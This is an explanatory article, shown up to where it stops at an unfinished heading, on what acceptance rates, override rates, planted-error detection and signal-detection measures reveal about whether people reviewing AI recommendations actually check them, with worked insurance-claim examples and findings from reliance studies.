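# How to interpret acceptance rates, override rates and detection of planted errors when people review AI recommendations

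## What is counted when people review AI recommendations

Many organisations now have an AI system recommend a decision and a person approve or reject it. The system might recommend that an insurer pay a claim, that a prison rate an inmate as low risk, or that a programmer's computer run a certain command. The person is there to catch the system's mistakes. To find out whether people do catch them, organisations and researchers count how often reviewers accept recommendations, how often they override them, and how many errors planted as a test they find.

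Suppose an AI system reads insurance claims and recommends paying or refusing each one, and a clerk makes the final decision. In one week, the clerk follows 97 of 100 recommendations. From this 97% acceptance rate, the clerk's manager can't tell whether the clerk read every file and found the system's only three mistakes, or approved recommendations without reading the files and rejected three by accident.

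Real workplaces produce figures like this one. Users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, approve 97% of the prompts that ask their permission for an action, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In Catalonia's prisons, psychologists, criminologists and social workers interview inmates and enter their findings into a program called RisCanvi, which rates the risk of violent reoffending, among other things, as high, medium or low. About a hundred staff known as validators then decide the final risk level. An official quoted in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* said the validators agree with the algorithm in 95% of cases, "if not more". RisCanvi uses a fixed statistical formula rather than machine learning, but its validators are in the same position as the clerk.

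### Acceptances, edits and overrides

An acceptance is a recommendation that the person follows unchanged, and the acceptance rate is the share of recommendations accepted. An override is a recommendation that the person rejects or replaces. An edit falls between the two, because the person keeps the recommendation but changes part of it, as when a clerk agrees to pay but lowers the amount.

Edits are hard to classify as acceptances or overrides because some change the decision much more than others. If a clerk corrects the spelling of a claimant's name, the edit shows that someone read the page but doesn't change the decision. Cutting the payment from 900 euros to 300 is close to rejecting the recommendation. An organisation that counts every edit as an acceptance will report a higher acceptance rate than one that counts them as overrides, even if their staff work in the same way. Readers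 therefore can't compare two published rates without knowing how each organisation counted edits.

None of these counts depends on whether the advice was any good. Once that comes in, each recommendation has four possible outcomes:

| | The AI was right | The AI was wrong | Total in the clerk's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The person followed the advice** | Correct acceptance | Accepted error | 97 |
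| **The person rejected the advice** | Detrimental override | Corrective override | 3 |

The log supplies the last column and nothing else. With row totals of 97 and 3, the number of accepted errors could be anything from 0 to 97. (The word "corrective" applies to the rejection, and not necessarily to what follows it. A clerk who rightly throws out a 900-euro payment may still put the wrong sum in its place.)

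Two rates describe a reviewer's skill. The detection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of right recommendations that the reviewer rejects. The gap between them reflects discrimination, which is the ability to tell right recommendations from wrong ones, whatever the overall acceptance rate. Someone who rejects half of all recommendations, whether right or wrong, has a detection rate of 50% but also a false rejection rate of 50%, and so shows no discrimination. The acceptance rate counts right and wrong recommendations together, so it depends on both the reviewer's behaviour and the AI's accuracy.

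### Why the columns are usually blank

To fill in the columns, somebody must know the right answer in each case. The insurer needs the system and the clerk because it can't easily get those answers otherwise.

Often nobody finds out whether a decision was right. If a clerk pays a fraudulent claim, the claimant keeps quiet and the file closes. A claimant whom the clerk wrongly refuses may well complain, so the errors that come to light are not a fair sample of all errors. Sometimes people discover an error, but too late to help. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes lawyers who filed a court brief without knowing that six of its citations were to cases a large language model had made up.

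Prisons have both difficulties. Reoffending can take years to show, and an inmate whom the staff keep inside has no chance to reoffend outside, so nobody learns whether the high rating was right. AlgorithmWatch found only one source of data on RisCanvi's performance, an official report from 2014. It gave a sensitivity of 77%, meaning that the algorithm had rated as medium or high risk 77 of every 100 inmates who went on to reoffend. The specificity was 57%: of every 100 who did not reoffend, 57 had a low rating. An outside investigator worked out from the same data that 82% of the predictions of reoffending were wrong. (AlgorithmWatch words the 77% the other way round, as the share of medium- and high-risk inmates who reoffended, but that cannot be true if 82% of such predictions were wrong.)

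Comparing the 82% with the validators' 95% does not show that the validators approve bad ratings. The 95% is one official's estimate and covers ratings of every kind, while the accuracy data come from an earlier version of the algorithm. It is also hard to call an individual rating wrong, since one inmate who stays out of trouble does not refute a rating of medium risk.

When an AI produces text, there may be no right answer to check it against. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a language model's output can be partly correct. For example, a summary with nine accurate sentences and one false one is hard to count as either correct or incorrect. They also note that people ask these systems about life choices, creative work and ethical questions, where no clear benchmark exists.

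One way around these problems is to plant errors, which means deliberately adding known flaws to the material to see whether reviewers catch them. For example, the manager might add ten claims to the queue with recommendations that are known to be wrong. If the clerk rejects four of those recommendations, the detection rate on planted errors is 40%, and the manager has a first number for the "wrong" column. Anthropic used this method in a study with paid testers, replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

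Ten planted errors give only a rough estimate of the share of errors a clerk catches, and they may be easier or harder to spot than the system's own mistakes. They also don't measure how often the clerk rejects correct recommendations. A clerk who refuses every recommendation will catch all ten, so the manager also needs some cases where the recommendation is known to be right.

### Overreliance, complacency and automation bias

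Overreliance means following the AI more than is warranted, and researchers often measure it as acceptance of wrong recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues give the example of a programmer who accepts suggested code with a security hole despite having the expertise to do otherwise. Underreliance means following the AI less than is warranted, and researchers usually measure it as rejection of right recommendations. Ibrahim and colleagues write that it can come from overconfidence in one's own ability or from distrust after the system has made mistakes.

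The same paper also applies a different test for overreliance. Three language models labeled 1,339 reports in the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported AI failures, by whether people had relied on a system "without adequate verification, supervision, or critical evaluation". This criterion concerns how people checked the output, rather than whether they accepted wrong output. The clerk who approves 97 claims unread is therefore overrelying even in a week when the system makes no mistakes, while a careful clerk who misses one ingenious forgery is not, despite having accepted an error.

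Automation complacency is a failure of checking in which a person monitors an automated system less than a stated standard requires and so misses its failures. Automation bias means using an automated recommendation instead of finding and weighing information oneself. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that they overlap and that attention is central to both. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Both problems affect experts as well as beginners. Simple practice does not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which affects teams as well as individuals. If that is right, a manager who sees a worrying number should expect little from reminding staff to be careful.

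Parasuraman and Manzey also found that automation bias leads to errors of both commission and omission. An error of commission is following bad advice, as when the system recommends paying a forged claim and the clerk pays it. An error of omission is missing a problem that the system didn't flag. Suppose the insurer changes its software to show a warning on suspicious claims and no message on the rest. If a forged claim then comes through without a warning, the clerk makes an error of omission by not checking the file, even though it is open.

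Omissions are easy to leave out of the statistics. If the log records only warnings, claims without one don't affect the acceptance rate or the override rate, and a clerk could have a perfect record on flagged claims while missing every fraud the software overlooked. To count omissions, the insurer has to treat the absence of a warning as a recommendation ("nothing wrong here") and then check a sample of those claims or plant errors among them. According to Ibrahim and colleagues, researchers often describe overreliance as a matter of commission, so a low figure for overreliance may not cover omissions.

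### Reliance and trust

Reliance is behaviour, and trust is an attitude. A claims clerk may think poorly of the system and still follow it because every override requires a written explanation and there are forty claims to finish by five o'clock. Ibrahim and colleagues list saving time and reducing workload among the reasons, other than trust, that people rely on a system. Conversely, Raees and Papangelis (2026) observe in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, without ever having assessed its advice.

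A staff survey cannot replace counts of what people do with AI recommendations. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, most of which collected ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness alongside behavioural measures, and concluded that such ratings do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI appropriately.

### Where the terms came from, and what remains unsettled

The vocabulary for describing how people review AI recommendations came from aviation, where safety analysts in the 1970s wrote of complacency in crews who assumed that their equipment was working and stopped checking it. At NASA, Billings, Lauber and colleagues (1976) announced plans to study human-factors problems related to automation, both on the ground and in the air. In 1981 Earl Wiener gave a paper at an aviation safety seminar asking whether "complacency" was a useful term, and the entry *Complacency*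 in SKYbrary, an aviation-safety reference, still notes that its use is disputed. The entry defines complacency as self-satisfaction combined with unawareness of danger, a state of mind that logs do not record.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, shifted the emphasis to what people do. In 1997 Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley sorted the failures into misuse (overreliance) and disuse (underreliance). Researchers studying AI advice adopted the distinction but have not agreed on how to measure it.

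Raees and Papangelis started from 729 search results and kept the 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision, as the table above does. Another ten used the appropriateness view, which also considers what the person thought before seeing the advice. It excludes cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because they don't show whether the person evaluated the advice or just already held the same view. The remaining two used the dominance view, which includes all cases and measures whether the AI led the person to a better or worse decision.

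The choice of which cases to count can change the same person's overreliance rate. Suppose the clerk writes down a decision to pay or refuse each of 100 claims before seeing the AI's, and the AI is wrong on 20 of them. On ten of those, the clerk had already made the same mistake and doesn't correct it. On the other ten, the clerk started with the right answer, kept it six times and switched to the AI's wrong answer four times. On the traditional view, the clerk accepted 14 of 20 wrong recommendations, so overreliance is 70%. On the appropriateness view, only the ten initial disagreements count, and the clerk switched in four of them, so overreliance is 40%. The formula for overreliance in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis divides those four cases by all the initial disagreements, including the ones where the AI was right. If the AI was right in another 20 disagreements, overreliance is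 4 out of 30, or about 13%.

An insurer that wants to know how many errors got through needs the 70% figure, while the 40% figure is more useful to a designer who wants to know how often the system's advice replaces a right answer. A reader who sees a percentage labelled "overreliance" has to find out what its numerator and denominator are.

Most approval queues don't collect the data needed to calculate figures like the 40% or the 13%. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice, but the clerk sees the recommendation as soon as the file opens. To get those measures, the insurer would have to make its clerks decide first, at least on a sample of claims, which would use some of the time the system was meant to save.

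## Why an acceptance rate alone cannot show whether people are checking

A clerk's acceptance rate depends on how often the AI is right, how often the clerk rejects correct recommendations, and how often the clerk rejects incorrect ones. The manager wants to know each separately, but the log combines them into one number.

### The acceptance formula

Let p be the AI's accuracy, the share of its recommendations that are right. Let f be the false rejection rate and d the detection rate. Right recommendations make up p of the total, and the clerk accepts 1 − f of them, so they add p(1 − f) to the acceptance rate. Wrong recommendations make up 1 − p of the total, and the clerk accepts 1 − d of them, which adds (1 − p)(1 − d). The acceptance rate, A, is the sum:

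A = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − d)

The acceptance rate is one number, and it cannot determine three unknowns: how often the AI is right, how often the reviewer catches its errors, and how often the reviewer rejects good recommendations. Suppose a clerk accepts 941 of 1,000 recommendations, a rate of 94.1%. The AI might have been right 941 times, and the clerk caught all 59 errors. Or the AI might have been right every time, and the clerk rejected 59 good recommendations. Or the AI might have been wrong 300 times, and the clerk caught 59 of those errors and accepted the other 241.

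Even when the AI's accuracy is known, an acceptance rate can't show whether people are checking. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and two reviewers are each given all of them. Reviewer A catches 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 2% of the right ones. Reviewer B doesn't read the files and rejects 5.9% of everything at random. Both reviewers accept 94.1% of the recommendations.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
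|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 50) | 40 | 3 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 950) | 19 | 56 |
| Acceptance rate | 94.1% | 94.1% |
| Errors let through | 10 | 47 |
| Share of overrides that are corrective | 68% | 5% |

The two have the same acceptance rate and the same override rate, but B lets through almost five times as many errors. Only 5% of B's overrides were corrective, which is what random rejection would produce, because the corrective share of random overrides equals the AI's error rate. If an audit finds that 30% of overrides were corrective, that is good evidence of checking when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, but no evidence of it when the AI is wrong 30% of the time.

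When an AI is usually right, its acceptance rate depends mostly on how people respond to its correct recommendations, because these far outnumber the wrong ones. If reviewer B began to catch every wrong recommendation and changed nothing else, the acceptance rate would fall from 94.1% to 89.4%. It would fall by almost the same amount if B caught no more errors but rejected another five in every hundred correct recommendations. If an AI is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer who goes from catching no errors to catching all of them lowers the acceptance rate by only one percentage point.

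### What the AI's accuracy adds

For yes-or-no decisions, the acceptance rate and the AI's accuracy together limit how accurate the final decisions can be. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) works out these limits, starting with a small example. An AI makes ten recommendations, seven right and three wrong, and a person follows seven of them. If those are the seven right ones, all ten final decisions are right. Each time the person follows a wrong recommendation in place of a right one, two decisions go wrong, because they have accepted bad advice once and rejected good advice once. Final accuracy can therefore be 100%, 80%, 60% or 40% with the same 70% acceptance rate.

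As long as people accept a larger share of recommendations than the AI gets wrong, final accuracy lies between p + A − 1 and 1 − |p − A|. For the two reviewers, that means between 89.1% and 99.1%. Reviewer A ends up at 97.1%, two points better than the AI alone. Reviewer B ends up at 89.7%, close to the worst possible result, because randomly rejecting the recommendations of a mostly right AI nearly always replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Schoeffer and colleagues prove more generally that people who cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones will, on average, never do better than the AI alone.

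They also show that people who accept a share of recommendations smaller than 2p − 1 must end up less accurate than the AI. For the insurer's AI, that threshold is 90%. If a clerk rejects 120 of 1,000 recommendations, at most 50 of those rejections can correct errors, so at least 70 of the rejected recommendations were right. A manager could therefore take frequent overrides as a sign of careful checking when the clerk is making the decisions worse.

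If the insurer also knows how accurate the final decisions were, it can fill in the whole table of outcomes. Each corrective override adds one right decision to the AI's total, and each detrimental override takes one away. Reviewer A made 59 overrides and ended with 971 right decisions, 21 more than the AI's 950. The number of corrective overrides is therefore half the sum of 59 and 21, which is 40, and the other 19 overrides were detrimental.

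Schoeffer and colleagues did this calculation for an earlier experiment on explanations, in which the AI was right about 67% of the time. People who saw static explanations followed the AI in 85.9% of cases and reached a final accuracy of 61.5%. They overrode wrong recommendations in 4.1% of all decisions and correct ones in 10.0%. If they had rejected the same number of recommendations at random, they would have overridden wrong ones in about 4.6% of all decisions, so they were no better than chance at choosing which to reject.

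The paper also proposes a score, Q, which runs from 0 for the worst final accuracy possible at a given acceptance rate to 1 for the best. The AI's accuracy can affect Q, although Schoeffer and colleagues write that it does not and that researchers can therefore use Q to compare studies of different systems. Whenever the acceptance rate is higher than the AI's accuracy, Q equals the share of overrides that correct an AI error. For someone who rejects recommendations at random, that share depends on how often the AI is wrong. Random rejection would have scored about 0.33 in the experiment on explanations, but would score 0.05 with an AI that is right 95% of the time.

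### Discrimination and willingness to reject

Reviewers differ in how well they can tell wrong recommendations from right ones and in how readily they reject recommendations. Signal detection theory, a method for describing how people pick out a signal from noise, measures the two separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI and must detect inaccurate and unfair outputs.

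In a simple model, each file leaves the reviewer with some degree of suspicion, and the reviewer rejects the recommendation when that suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong recommendations cause more suspicion on average than correct ones, but the two groups overlap because some good claims look odd and some forgeries look fine. Discrimination is the distance between the two groups' averages, while willingness to reject depends on where the reviewer sets the threshold.

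The usual formulas, as given by Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, are:

d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the hit rate and F is the false alarm rate. Z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For a reviewer of AI recommendations, a hit is the rejection of a wrong one, so H is the detection rate and F is the false rejection rate. The measure d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is different from the detection rate d. Here a higher c means more reluctance to reject. Reviewer A has a d′ of 2.9 and a c of 0.6. Reviewer B has a c of 1.6 and a d′ of zero, which means that B does not distinguish wrong recommendations from right ones.

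A supervisor's complaint about delays might make reviewer A more reluctant to reject recommendations, but no less able to tell right ones from wrong ones. If the false rejection rate falls from 2% to 0.1%, the detection rate falls from 80% to 42%. The acceptance rate rises to 97.8%, and 29 errors get through instead of 10. If A becomes stricter instead and rejects 10% of the right recommendations, the detection rate rises to 95%, the acceptance rate drops to 86%, and only three errors get through. The reviewer's ability is the same in all three cases. The corrective share of overrides also changes, from 96% when A is reluctant to 33% when A is strict, so this share doesn't measure ability on its own either.

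An experiment by Benk and Miller shows that the threshold can shift without a significant change in accuracy. They gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present in each set. Some people worked alone. Three groups got recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time, either with nothing else, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring alternatives. Another group got only the tools. Accuracy and d′ did not differ significantly between the groups. But all three groups that got recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present, as shown by a c 0.19 to 0.34 lower than that of people working alone. The group with only the tools showed no significant shift. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′, but their knowledge made no difference to c.

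Each person made only 20 judgements, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference in d′. It also measured how readily people said yes to a theme, which is not quite the same as how readily they rejected the AI's recommendations. Still, a researcher who compared only the groups' accuracy would have concluded that the recommendations changed nothing.

Reviewers can read carefully and still have a low d′, because on some tasks people can't tell right answers from wrong ones. In an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019), people who tried to separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones without help were right about 51% of the time, barely better than chance. On that task, a careful reviewer could have much the same d′ as one who never opened the files. The result is equally bad for the insurer, but the remedy is different, since telling the careful reviewer to pay attention won't help.

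### When the person would have agreed anyway

An acceptance may mean that the AI persuaded the clerk, or that the clerk had already reached the same answer. The log records both in the same way. So do eight of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, which report an "agreement fraction", another name for the acceptance rate. Eight of the 22 report a "switch fraction", the share of decisions that people changed after they saw the advice. The switch fraction leaves out prior agreement, but neither figure separates correct advice from incorrect advice.

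Most of an acceptance rate can come from cases where people had already reached the same answer as the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on subjects including skin cancer, deepfake videos and the re-arrest of offenders. The AI was right 77% of the time, and on average people's own answers differed from the AI's in about a third of cases. People adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it disagreed with them and was right, and kept their own answer 80% of the time when it disagreed and was wrong.

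Those averages make it possible to sketch what happens in 100 typical cases, on the assumption that nobody abandons an answer that the AI shares:

| | Cases | AI's answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 10 |
| AI right, person wrong | 21 | 7 |
| AI wrong, person right | 13 | 3 |

The acceptance rate is about 76%, but in nearly nine in ten of those acceptances, the person already had the same answer as the AI. Of the 13 accepted errors, only three resulted from the AI's influence, and the person would have made the other ten without it.

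These people were reluctant to take advice, even though their acceptance rate was 76%. Berger and colleagues apply signal detection theory only to disagreements, counting the adoption of right advice as a hit and the adoption of wrong advice as a false alarm. The average hit rate of 34% and false alarm rate of 20% give a d′ of about 0.4, which is poor discrimination, and a c of about 0.6. Because a hit is now an acceptance, a positive c means a tendency to reject advice, the opposite of what it meant for reviewers A and B. Anyone comparing values of c between papers therefore needs to know what counts as a hit in each.

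### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines reliance as the probability that a person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from the person's own. It leaves reliance undefined when the two answers agree.

Guo and colleagues began from a contradiction in earlier research. In many experiments, people with an AI adviser do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet when researchers look for the cause, they often find people accepting wrong advice, which suggests that they should follow it less. Appropriate reliance is usually defined as following the AI when it is right and not when it is wrong. Guo and colleagues argue that this definition does not distinguish between two kinds of failure. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely overall, or they may follow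 it about as often as they should but in the wrong cases.

The framework separates the two by comparing four scores. Suppose a clerk decides each claim before seeing the AI's answer, and they disagree on 100 claims. On 60 of these, the file supports the AI's answer, which is right 80% of the time. On the other 40, the file supports the clerk's answer, which is right 70% of the time.

- The baseline is the better of two blanket policies, always following the AI or never following it. Always following the AI gives 60 right decisions.
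- The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees from each file which answer is the better bet. It is 76, and the ideal decision-maker follows the AI on 60 claims.
- The clerk follows the AI on 70 claims, which is too many. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it on 70, but could choose which, would get 72 right.
- The clerk actually gets 64 right, having followed the AI on 52 of the claims where it was the better bet and on 18 where it wasn't.

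Good judgement could add at most 16 decisions, the gap between the baseline and the benchmark. The clerk loses four of these (76 − 72, or 25% of the gap) by following the AI the wrong number of times, which is called reliance loss. The clerk loses another eight (72 − 64, or 50%) by following it in the wrong cases, which is called discrimination loss. The clerk does overrely on the AI, but correcting that alone would recover only half as many decisions as choosing better when to follow it at the same level of reliance.

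Guo and colleagues measure losses in payoff, so they don't treat every departure from the ideal rate as equally serious. If the clerk and the AI were both guessing, any level of reliance from 0% to 100% would produce the same result, so no level would be too high. Guo and colleagues also judge the decision by what the person could have known. Following an AI that had a 90% chance of being right is a sound choice even when the AI turns out to be wrong.

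They reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. People with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone, but adding explanations of the AI's answers brought no significant further improvement. The explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations led people to rely on the AI too much.

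Guo and colleagues agree that people relied on the AI too much, with or without explanations. But they found that this overreliance barely lowered scores. An ideal decision-maker who followed the AI just as often would have scored almost as well as one free to choose any level of reliance. Nearly all the loss in score came from following the AI on the wrong questions. If that is right, a warning to trust the AI less would have barely improved scores. Guo and colleagues suggest giving people explanations that help them see where the AI tends to succeed and fail.

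The discrimination loss depends on how good the ideal decision-maker is, which is hard to estimate when every question is different. The main analysis assumes the ideal decision-maker knew the patterns in the experiment's own data in advance, which sets the standard too high. Guo and colleagues repeated the calculation with similar questions grouped together, which sets the standard too low, and again found that discrimination loss was the larger part. The framework also assumes that the person chooses either their own first answer or the AI's, but an LSAT question offers other options.

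Poor discrimination isn't the main problem in every task. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed Lai and Tan's experiment with hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time. A reviewer with a 100% acceptance rate (the baseline) would have done nearly as well on that task as the ideal decision-maker (the benchmark).

### A score for each direction of error

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, also leave out the cases where the AI merely confirms what the person thought. They see an ethical reason for doing so as well as a statistical one: it matters whether an AI talked someone into a wrong decision or the person would have got it wrong alone. Instead of a single level of reliance, they report two proportions:

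- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the person kept their own answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong.

Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance would both be 100% for someone who always knew when to follow the AI. Schemmer and colleagues tested the measure on 200 people, each of whom judged 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers chose the reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them. Without explanations, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to 38.9%, a borderline significant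 difference (p = 0.05). Relative self-reliance was 69.5%, not significantly different.

Without explanations, people kept a right answer 71.9% of the time when the AI was wrong, so they switched to a wrong one 28.1% of the time. They switched to a right answer 29.6% of the time when the AI was right, so they were almost as likely to follow it when it was wrong as when it was right. Schemmer and colleagues read the 71.9% as evidence that these people could recognise wrong advice, but it mostly reflects a habit of sticking with the first answer. With explanations, people switched to a right answer 38.9% of the time and to a wrong one 30.5% of the time, a small sign that they could tell right advice from wrong. Accuracy with the AI was not significantly higher than accuracy without it in either group.

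Either proportion alone has the same weakness as the acceptance rate. A person can reach 100% relative self-reliance by ignoring every recommendation, or 100% relative AI reliance by following every one, without checking any of them.

### What each measure requires

Every measure beyond the acceptance rate needs information that an approval log does not contain.

| Measure | What the insurer needs besides its log |
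|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | Nothing |
| Detection rate, false rejection rate, d′ and c | The right answer for a sample of claims that includes both right and wrong recommendations |
| Corrective and detrimental overrides, as calculated by Schoeffer and colleagues | The accuracy of the AI and of the final decisions on the same claims, for yes-or-no decisions |
| Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance (Schemmer and colleagues) | The right answers, and the clerk's own answer before seeing the AI's |
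| Reliance loss and discrimination loss (Guo and colleagues) | The right answers, the clerk's own prior answer, a value for each outcome, and enough data to estimate which answer was the better bet on each claim |

The insurer can count the errors that get through from the detection rate and the AI's accuracy alone. If it doesn't know the AI's accuracy, it could solve the acceptance formula for it using the detection and false rejection rates. It needs the clerk's prior answer only to tell which of the missed errors the clerk would have made without the AI.

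Asking people to answer before they see the AI's recommendation changes how they behave. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrest in which some people made their own prediction before seeing the AI's and others saw the AI's from the start. Those who answered first had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Schoeffer and colleagues found something similar in an experiment with everyday images. When people answered first, the share of recommendations they accepted was closer to the share the AI got right, but their final decisions were less accurate.

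One likely reason is that people stick to an answer once they have given it. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles each disagreement between the first person and the AI. When the AI was right, the second person sided with it 71% of the time, whereas people who had already given a different answer switched to the AI's only 34% of the time. Reluctance to switch may not explain the whole gap, since the people who had already answered had all got the case wrong and may have been weaker judges. Still, a clerk who must record a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation is doing a somewhat different job from one who sees it as soon as the file opens, so reliance figures from the first job may not hold for the second.

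The insurer could instead have other clerks decide a sample of the same claims without the AI. In the framework of Guo and colleagues, the person who supplies the human answer need not make the final decision. The comparison would show how often a typical clerk would have agreed with the AI anyway, without disrupting normal work. It would not show whether the clerk who approved a particular claim had reached the same answer independently or had simply accepted the AI's answer.

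## When accepting some errors is the right choice

Suppose the insurer audits a sample of claims and finds that its clerk catches only 40% of wrong recommendations. The clerk may still be working sensibly, because checking takes time the clerk could spend on other work, and some errors cost the insurer less than finding them would.

### Why a missed failure doesn't prove complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that people who monitor automated equipment alongside other work should check a reliable system only occasionally. They will then miss some failures, however conscientious they are. Moray and Inagaki were responding to researchers who treated missed failures as evidence of complacency, as in the 1993 experiment *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, where people missed more failures when the automation's reliability stayed constant. Moray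 developed the argument in 2003.

To show that an operator was complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal operator would look, given the job's other demands, and then show that the real operator looked less often. Moray called looking at the optimal rate "eutactic" behaviour and looking more often scepticism. By this standard, an operator who never looks is complacent even if nothing fails. Missing a failure doesn't prove complacency, because an operator who looks at the optimal rate can still miss one.

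Moray and Inagaki also objected to the word "complacent" because it blames the operator for what may be "the fault of poor systems design" (quoted by Aerossurance, an aviation consultancy). If the insurer's software shows the recommendation on one screen and keeps the claimant's documents six clicks away, checking is laborious, and the designer is partly responsible for the clerk's low detection rate.

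Better design doesn't always help people detect more errors, though. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people checked the work of an AI agent that operates a computer. With the usual display, a long list of the agent's steps and summaries, they missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy hardly changed.

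### When a check pays for itself

Both the cost and the effectiveness of a check matter in the simplest model of the clerk's choice. Let p again be the AI's accuracy, and let d be the chance that a check catches a recommendation that is wrong. L is the loss from an accepted error and c is the cost of the check. A check is worthwhile when

(1 − p) · d · L > c

Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 80% of errors. If the AI is right 99% of the time, checking 100 claims takes 100 minutes and catches 0.8 errors on average, so checking saves time only if a missed error would waste more than 125 minutes. If the AI is right 95% of the time, checking catches four errors on average, and the threshold falls to 25 minutes.

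An insurer that needs an hour to correct a mistake should therefore have its clerk check every claim when the AI is 95% accurate and none when it is 99% accurate. At 99%, the clerk's acceptance rate should be 100% and the detection rate zero.

The formula leaves out some drawbacks of checking. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes the work of redoing the task after a reviewer catches an error, and the chance that the reviewer gets it wrong. Suppose an uncaught error wastes 60 minutes, redoing the claim takes 15, and the clerk gets it right 90% of the time. Catching an error then saves 39 minutes on average (90% of 60, less 15) instead of 60. If the AI is right 97% of the time, a one-minute check that seemed to save 1.4 minutes per claim now saves just over 0.9, so it is no longer worth doing.

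Checks can also lead people to reject good advice. Reviewer A from the previous section, who caught 80% of wrong recommendations and rejected 2% of right ones, improved on an AI that was right 95% of the time. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, the same reviewer would correct 0.8 decisions in every hundred and make about two right ones wrong. Final accuracy would fall from 99% to 97.8%, so the checks would do harm even if they took no time.

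### How long a check should take

A clerk can also glance at a file or study it for a quarter of an hour. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely than the last to reveal an error. If a file contains an error that takes κ minutes to find on average, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ).

In Lijo's example, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and an error that gets through costs 600. Checking pays only if the AI's error rate is above a break-even point of κ/(L − R), where R is the repair time. Here that is 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above that point, the best policy is to keep checking until only 0.85% of all drafts would still go out with an error, and then stop. Lijo's formulas give these results:

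| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Share of errors caught | Drafts that go out with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

When the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, the ideal reviewer's detection rate falls from 83% to 15%. Reviewers whose detection rate drops this way after an upgrade have adjusted as they should, though a manager might suspect them of laziness. The upgrade makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the reviewer responds to the lower error rate with shorter checks. Fewer errors get through only if the AI's error rate falls below the break-even point.

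The constant 0.85% depends on the assumed shape of the search. Lijo found that it varies under other assumptions, for example if the reviewer stops at the first error.

### Rare, very large losses

L in the formula is an average, so a few disasters can dominate it. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time and 99 of every 100 errors take 20 minutes to fix. If those were the only errors, a one-minute check that catches 80% of them would save about ten seconds per claim. But if the other error in every 100 leads to a lawsuit that takes up 500 hours of staff time, the average loss rises to 320 minutes. The same check then saves about two and a half minutes per claim, which is more than the minute it takes, so the clerk should check every claim.

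The clerk is unlikely to learn this from experience. The lawsuit arises once in 10,000 claims, so a clerk who handles 5,000 a year has about a 60% chance of a year without one. In such a year, every error the clerk sees costs little, and checking looks like a waste of time.

If the file shows which claims could go badly wrong, perhaps because they involve large sums, the clerk can check those and accept the AI's recommendations on the rest without checking. This policy could produce a low overall detection rate and still prevent most of the loss. To judge it, the insurer would need a separate detection rate for the claims where an error is expensive.

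### Whether people check as much as they should

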